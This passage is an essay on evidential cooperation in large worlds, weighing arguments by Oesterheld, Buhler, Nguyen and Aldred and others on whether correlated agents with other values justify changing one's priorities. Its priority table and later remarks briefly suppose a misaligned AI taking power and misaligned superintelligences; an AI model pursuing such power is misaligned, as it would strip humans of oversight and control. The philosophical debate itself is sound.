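Concentrating on the values we know requires far less knowledge than guessing what aliens want, because cooperators can ask each other. According to Gloor, it also makes it more likely that alien civilisations will do the same. Our own values would then gain mainly from civilisations where similar values already exist, but a large multiverse may contain a great many of these. Gloor argues that including more value systems is not always better, because each one takes time to study and reduces the attention the others receive. He concedes that the proposal relies heavily on intuition and that its errors might cancel out the gains.

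### Leaving the details to wiser successors

Finnveden expects future agents to be better placed to act on ECL, partly because they will know much more about what others value. He suggests mostly modest changes for people today and describes them as speculative.

| Issue | Suggested change | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| How a misaligned AI treats alien civilisations | Work more on making it cooperative | 1.5 to 10 times as valuable as before |
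| Other people's values about the universe as a whole | Care about them alongside one's own | At least 10 percent as much as one's own |
| Human extinction from causes other than AI | Slightly lower priority, since aliens may settle some of the space | Prevention probably keeps at least half its value |
| A misaligned AI taking power | Slightly lower priority, if our decisions correlate with those of distant AIs | Prevention probably keeps at least half its value |
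| What humanity should do with an aligned AI | Leave most questions for later, but guard against rash commitments | No estimate |

The advice to leave this question to wiser successors gives guidance only if it changes what someone does now. Finnveden notes that ECL gives us a reason to build a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation, but we already had good reasons to do that. Nguyen and Aldred argue that we could lose the opportunity to cooperate by waiting. We might build a misaligned AI, the people who control an aligned one might not want it to consider ECL, or an aligned one might make grave errors in reasoning about such unfamiliar questions. These possibilities justify acting now only if our actions can make a lasting difference, which they couldn't if later people and AI systems would reach the same conclusions about ECL whatever we did.

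It is also unclear what people could do now. One commenter on the FAQ thought humans are unlikely to solve decision theory in time to build the answer into AI systems, and proposed making these systems good at philosophy so that they could solve it themselves. Nguyen agreed with much of this and gave a lack of exciting ideas for interventions as one reason for not working on the agenda full time.

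Work on AI cooperation may also compete with work on alignment, as Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge. Suppose a project raises the chance of successful cooperation with distant agents by 1 percentage point and lowers the chance of an aligned AI by 0.1 points. The project is worthwhile only if successful cooperation is worth more than a tenth as much as alignment. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that ratio, but someone who prefers to leave ECL to her successors still has to guess the ratio when she decides what to work on.

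DiGiovanni's doubt about correlation with agents whose values differ applies to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences, so our wiser successors would face it too. If the doubt is justified, they could learn exactly what distant agents want and still have little reason to provide it.

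## Does ignorance justify acting only on our own values?

Someone who trusts neither broad proxies nor wiser successors can act only on her own values, the only ones she knows well. According to the prevalence form of the objection, she should do this, because we will never be sure how common any other value system is. Oesterheld replies that we do not know how common our own values are either.

According to ECL, an agent does best by her own values across the multiverse if she maximises the compromise utility function where she lives, even when she is unsure what that function contains. To justify acting only on her own values, she therefore has to show that doing so is, as far as she can tell, the best way to maximise the compromise function. Her ignorance alone does not show this. Oesterheld therefore restates the objection as the claim that our own values are the only term in the function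 we can be certain about, and that all the others are too uncertain to contribute much.

He accepts that this could be true for someone who grew up on a planet where everybody shared her values, since she would have no reason to give much weight to any particular alternative. But people on Earth value many different things, and whatever a person here values, some other value system probably has about as many supporters. That person has no better evidence that her own values are common elsewhere than that the other system's values are.

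Suppose she understands two other value systems, each about as popular on Earth as her own. She can produce 3 units of value for her own system or 2 units for each of the other two. She has no idea whether the weight w of each system is large or tiny, but she expects it to be the same for all three. The first option is worth 3w and the second 4w, so the second is better whatever w is. Her uncertainty about prevalence doesn't change which option is better, because it affects her own values as much as the others.

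However, the example assumes that she knows how to help the other two systems. Without that knowledge, she would be right to serve herself. Oesterheld's reply therefore answers doubts about how common other values are, but not about what those values require.

The reply also leaves open which agents count toward the compromise. The weights depend on the agents who correlate with us, which gives our own values an advantage. Any exact copies of a person correlate with her and share her values, but she can be much less sure that anyone with different values correlates with her.

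### Do agents with other values decide as we do?

Oesterheld argues that agents with very different values from ours often make decisions that correlate with ours, because they can adopt the same decision theory. A decision theory is a method for pursuing goals, whatever they are, so an agent's decision theory is largely independent of its values. He imagines a version of Hofstadter's game whose players are all sadists and whose prizes are hours in which to torture a victim. If their decisions correlate strongly enough, each sadist gets more hours when everyone cooperates, so cooperating is rational for them, though morally they ought to defect.

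He claims this independence only in principle. In practice he expects some connection between values and ways of deciding, but thinks it "very unlikely" that the connection is strong enough to make ECL much less relevant. This judgement matters because, as he notes, if all correlated agents had our values, ECL would not change what we do, except where agents with the same goals need to coordinate.

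Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, disputes the step from a shared decision theory to correlated decisions. He wrote the piece in June 2023 and published it later, with a warning that it may not reflect his current views and that he had put them more strongly than he held them. He accepts that humans should in theory practise ECL. But he argues that two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents meet three conditions:

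1. They have compatible decision theories.
2. They form beliefs in similar ways, so that the same evidence leads them to the same view of whether their decisions correlate.
3. They have received compatible evidence.

The example of the sadists concerns only the first condition. Buhler thinks the other two are extremely demanding, especially for humans. A person may react differently to the same fact depending on her mood or on who tells her, so even two versions of her on different days may not correlate. Buhler says that on an ambitious day, he would look for reasons to think that he and another player correlate, estimate how strongly, and work out whether to cooperate. On another day, he would assume the search was not worth his time and defect.

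Supporters of ECL recognise part of the problem. In their FAQ, Nguyen and Aldred point out that a distant superintelligence might already know everything about us, including what we do. Our actions might then be fixed from its perspective, so it could not influence them. A commenter on the FAQ makes the related point that two agents may be alike until one of them takes up ECL, and the change may destroy the similarity that gave her a reason to cooperate. ECL therefore requires their decisions to correlate even after each has taken the correlation into account.

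### Are correlated agents a fair sample?

Even if we correlate with some agents who have other values, we still need to know what those values are. Buhler reconstructs the case for thinking we can find out, which he calls the strong representativity argument:

1. The values of our correlated agents are roughly representative of the values of all agents who practise ECL.
2. We have some clues about what agents who practise ECL value, how common each value system is and how to help.
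3. So we should change our priorities.

Buhler accepts the second premise and thinks Oesterheld makes a good case for it, so his criticism would stand even if the evidence about evolved values were much better. He rejects the first premise, which he finds implicit in Oesterheld's paper. He argues that correlated decisions usually come from a shared origin, such as common genes, experiences or architecture, and that a shared origin also shapes what agents value. If we learn that Alix's decisions correlate with Alice's, we should therefore expect Alix's values to be closer to Alice's than those of a random practitioner of ECL.

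The second ground is hard to dispute. To support the first, Buhler imagines that Alice, after lunch, plays a prisoner's dilemma against two opponents. One is Alice before lunch, and the other is a random practitioner of ECL who shares no common origin with her. Most people would expect her choice to correlate more with that of her earlier self. Buhler compares this with animals that look and behave exactly alike. Such animals are usually related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features.

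The lunch example shows that one near-copy correlates with Alice more strongly than one stranger does, but not that most of her influence is on near-copies, because that also depends on how many of each there are. If her influence is 0.5 on each of 1,000 near-copies and 0.001 on each of a billion strangers, her decision results in 500 matching decisions among the near-copies and a million among the strangers. Buhler partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the gains might be fairly large even if only a tiny proportion of correlated agents have different values. But a larger universe would contain more near-copies as well as more strangers, so size alone does not change the proportion.

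Buhler then considers a weaker argument with two premises. The first is that our correlated agents *with different values* are representative of everyone who practises ECL. The second is that we can estimate how many of these agents there are for each one who shares our values, and that the ratio is not negligible. He doubts the first because an agent with different values must have followed one of a few narrow paths to end up deciding as Alice does, and it would be surprising if every value system were equally likely to lead there. He doubts the second because he knows of no way to estimate the ratio when so much depends on small accidents.

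These doubts are in some tension. If accidents of mood determine which agents correlate, correlation has little to do with values, and correlated agents should be a roughly fair sample. If shared origins determine it, the sample is predictably biased towards values like ours. Buhler can reply that both happen, so most correlated agents resemble us and the rest have values we cannot predict.

But an unpredictable bias need not change our best estimate. Suppose 30 percent of agents who practise ECL care mainly about welfare. Among Alice's correlated agents with different values, the share might be 10 percent or 50 percent. If she has no reason to think either more likely, her best estimate is still 30 percent, and she can use it to calculate expected utility. Someone who thinks such deep ignorance doesn't justify any single number will reject this step. DiGiovanni has elsewhere called the uncritical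 acceptance of precise probabilities one of the deeper mistakes in "orthodox rationalist" thinking.

Buhler also considers whether Alice could do without a representative sample by tracing every plausible path to correlation with her and predicting the values at the end of each. He thinks this would take extraordinarily accurate simulations, which would apply only to her and probably use more resources than they gained. With cruder simulations, he expects her to be a "sucker" who gives up something and gets nothing back, partly because there are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to help. That may be true, but trying could still be worthwhile. If nine attempts in ten merely waste resources, the policy still has a positive expected value when a success is worth more than ten times the resources used in an attempt.

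### How much influence is enough?

Buhler's default is that Alice should do what she would have done without ECL until someone produces strong evidence for a change. How much evidence she needs depends on how much less she influences agents with other values than agents with her own. Nguyen and Aldred's model of a million agents, in which the chooser has twice as much influence on each agent who shares her values as on each of the others, makes it possible to work this out. Her expected benefits break down as follows:

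| Where the benefit comes from | If she keeps | If she cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Her own action | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents who share her values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

These figures imply a break-even ratio, which Nguyen and Aldred do not calculate. Cooperating would be no better than keeping if her influence on each agent with other values fell from 50 percent to about 34 percent of her influence on each agent who shares her values. This assumes that agents with other values achieve all the good they intend for her. At the original 50 percent ratio, they need to achieve only about 69 percent of that good for cooperating to match keeping.

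For cooperation to be worthwhile, the ratio of the two influences multiplied by the share of the intended benefit that arrives must exceed about 0.34. If she influenced everyone equally, about a third of the benefit would have to arrive. With a ratio of 0.4, about 86 percent would have to. So the more someone doubts the correlation, the more confident they must be that others' values can be known for cooperation to be worthwhile, and vice versa.

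In this model, the most important part of Buhler's argument is the claim about shared origins, which, if true, would mean that the agent loses more influence over agents with other values than over agents with her own. If correlation were so fragile that every influence was half as large, keeping would yield about $11 and cooperating about $15, so she should still cooperate. The overall level of influence matters only when it is so low, or the agents are so few, that the dollar she could keep outweighs her influence on the others. Examples about mood and lunch therefore count against cooperation mainly if they show that she loses more influence over agents with other values.

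DiGiovanni reaches a similar conclusion by sketching a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. Buhler considers DiGiovanni's piece a better statement of his own case. (The Center on Long-Term Risk dates it to December 2025, but Buhler cites it as written in 2023 and published in 2024.) DiGiovanni's abstract doesn't quantify "much more". In the million-agent model, agents would have to correlate about three times as much with those who share their values as with others for cooperation to stop being worthwhile, or about 40 times as much if cooperators could produce $30 worth of value instead of $3.

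Nguyen and Aldred call the size of this ratio "highly contested" and take no joint position on it, though Nguyen personally thinks we have enough influence on agents with different values for cooperation to be worthwhile. They argue for such influence on the grounds that good reasoning tends to converge. Capable agents should approach the objectively rational way to reason if there is one, and successful agents should still tend to reason in similarly effective ways if there isn't. This directly answers Buhler's claim that correlation usually comes from a shared origin. But it gives us more reason to expect distant agents to have similar decision theories, and perhaps similar ways of forming beliefs, than to expect them to have compatible evidence. The argument is also more convincing for mature civilisations than for humans whose conclusions depend on their mood.

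Even a favourable average ratio could be misleading. Nguyen and Aldred point out that misaligned superintelligences may have the most power to benefit us, but we may have little influence on them. We may have a lot of influence on near-copies of ourselves in other branches of a quantum multiverse, but they have less power and would mostly serve our values anyway. The model also doesn't account for the possibility that agents with very rare values have no reason to cooperate. A member of a group of only 100 among the million would get about $1.20 by keeping and 30 cents by cooperating. If she keeps for that reason, our cooperating is no evidence that she will cooperate.

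Oesterheld is more optimistic about the overall gains. According to the FAQ, he estimates that acting on ECL is worth as much to his values as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in his own resources and those of the agents he strongly influences who share his values. In the model, cooperating is worth about 1.4 times as much as keeping, just below his range. His estimate is a personal judgement he gave in conversation.

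It is hard to see how anyone could measure the ratio. Evidential decision theory uses the chooser's own conditional probabilities, as the philosopher Arif Ahmed stresses in a passage that the FAQ quotes, whereas Buhler treats correlation as an objective fact and, for simplicity, as all or nothing. If the probabilities are the chooser's own, two people can disagree about how similar a distant agent is to them, with no experiment to settle it. Even a small chance of correlation also gives the chooser some influence. If Alice thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a stranger's decision matches hers perfectly, and otherwise no connection, her influence on him is 0.001.

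Such small chances add up reliably only if they are fairly independent. The FAQ borrows Oesterheld's example of a box of a million balls, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. If those chances are independent, the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls. But Alice's chances of influencing different strangers are not independent, because if Buhler is right that unrelated agents hardly ever come to decide alike, he is right about nearly all of them at once. So she would probably influence no strangers, but have a small chance of influencing a great many. Nguyen and Aldred accept that ECL would in that case resemble a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff determines what to do. They think this pattern is likely only for someone very confident in causal decision theory. Buhler's argument does not rely on causal decision theory, so it gives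 another reason to take the pattern seriously.

### Partners, commitments and cluelessness

Nguyen and Aldred also consider that we might be able to cooperate only with a narrow set of agents. For example, decision-making processes might form several clusters, with each agent influencing only others in its own cluster. They reply that the values in our cluster may still roughly represent those of a larger group that is easier to study, such as all evolved civilisations and their digital descendants. If so, we would have fewer partners but the same compromise to maximise. That our cluster is representative is essentially the premise Buhler rejects, and the FAQ says only that it might be true. To answer him, Nguyen and Aldred would need evidence that whatever separates the clusters has little to do with values.

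The surveys Oesterheld collected provide a little evidence on both sides. The weak correlations among philosophers suggest that decision theory and values can vary independently, while the pattern on LessWrong is what we would expect if a common intellectual background shapes both. Neither result is evidence about agents who meet all three of Buhler's conditions.

Nguyen and Aldred's proposal of a general commitment to other cooperators' values answers Buhler more directly, because agents would need to reason alike only about whether to make the commitment. The FAQ commenter who was unconvinced by this proposal argues that the commitment may not be enough. Suppose a person makes it and later faces a concrete choice in which one action is much better for others' values than for her own. If she takes that action, her decision may be evidence about agents in similar situations, but it may not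 be evidence about agents still deciding whether to make the commitment, because she now knows more than she did at that stage. The commenter is not confident about this, but if it is correct, the set of correlated agents narrows again each time someone has to act on the commitment.

The FAQ's reply about cluelessness, meaning deep uncertainty about whether our actions do more good than harm, addresses a different worry. We might have acausal influence over things we do not understand, with chaotic effects that could make cooperation harmful overall. Nguyen and Aldred answer that we have these effects whether or not we try to cooperate. The effects are just as much a problem for someone who ignores ECL and works on farm animal welfare.

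That seems right, but it does not address Buhler's main point, which is about the intended effects of cooperation. We cannot tell which values our correlated agents want us to promote, whereas someone who works on farm animal welfare at least knows what she is trying to achieve. The reply does show that his default has risks too. If Alice changes nothing, that is evidence that her correlated agents change nothing either, including any who could have helped her while giving up little.

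A person could also decide to act as though the world were small, because she would know what to do only in a small world. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable with this wager. They suspect that anyone who always assumed away the situations in which she is clueless would have to accept many other uncomfortable wagers.

Buhler now seems closer to the FAQ's claim that cluelessness is not a special problem for ECL. In the note he added on publication, he is amused that in 2023 he was still keen on other speculative altruistic projects backed by "seemingly arbitrary" best guesses. If those projects fail for the same reason as ECL, Alice cannot simply return to what she was doing before.
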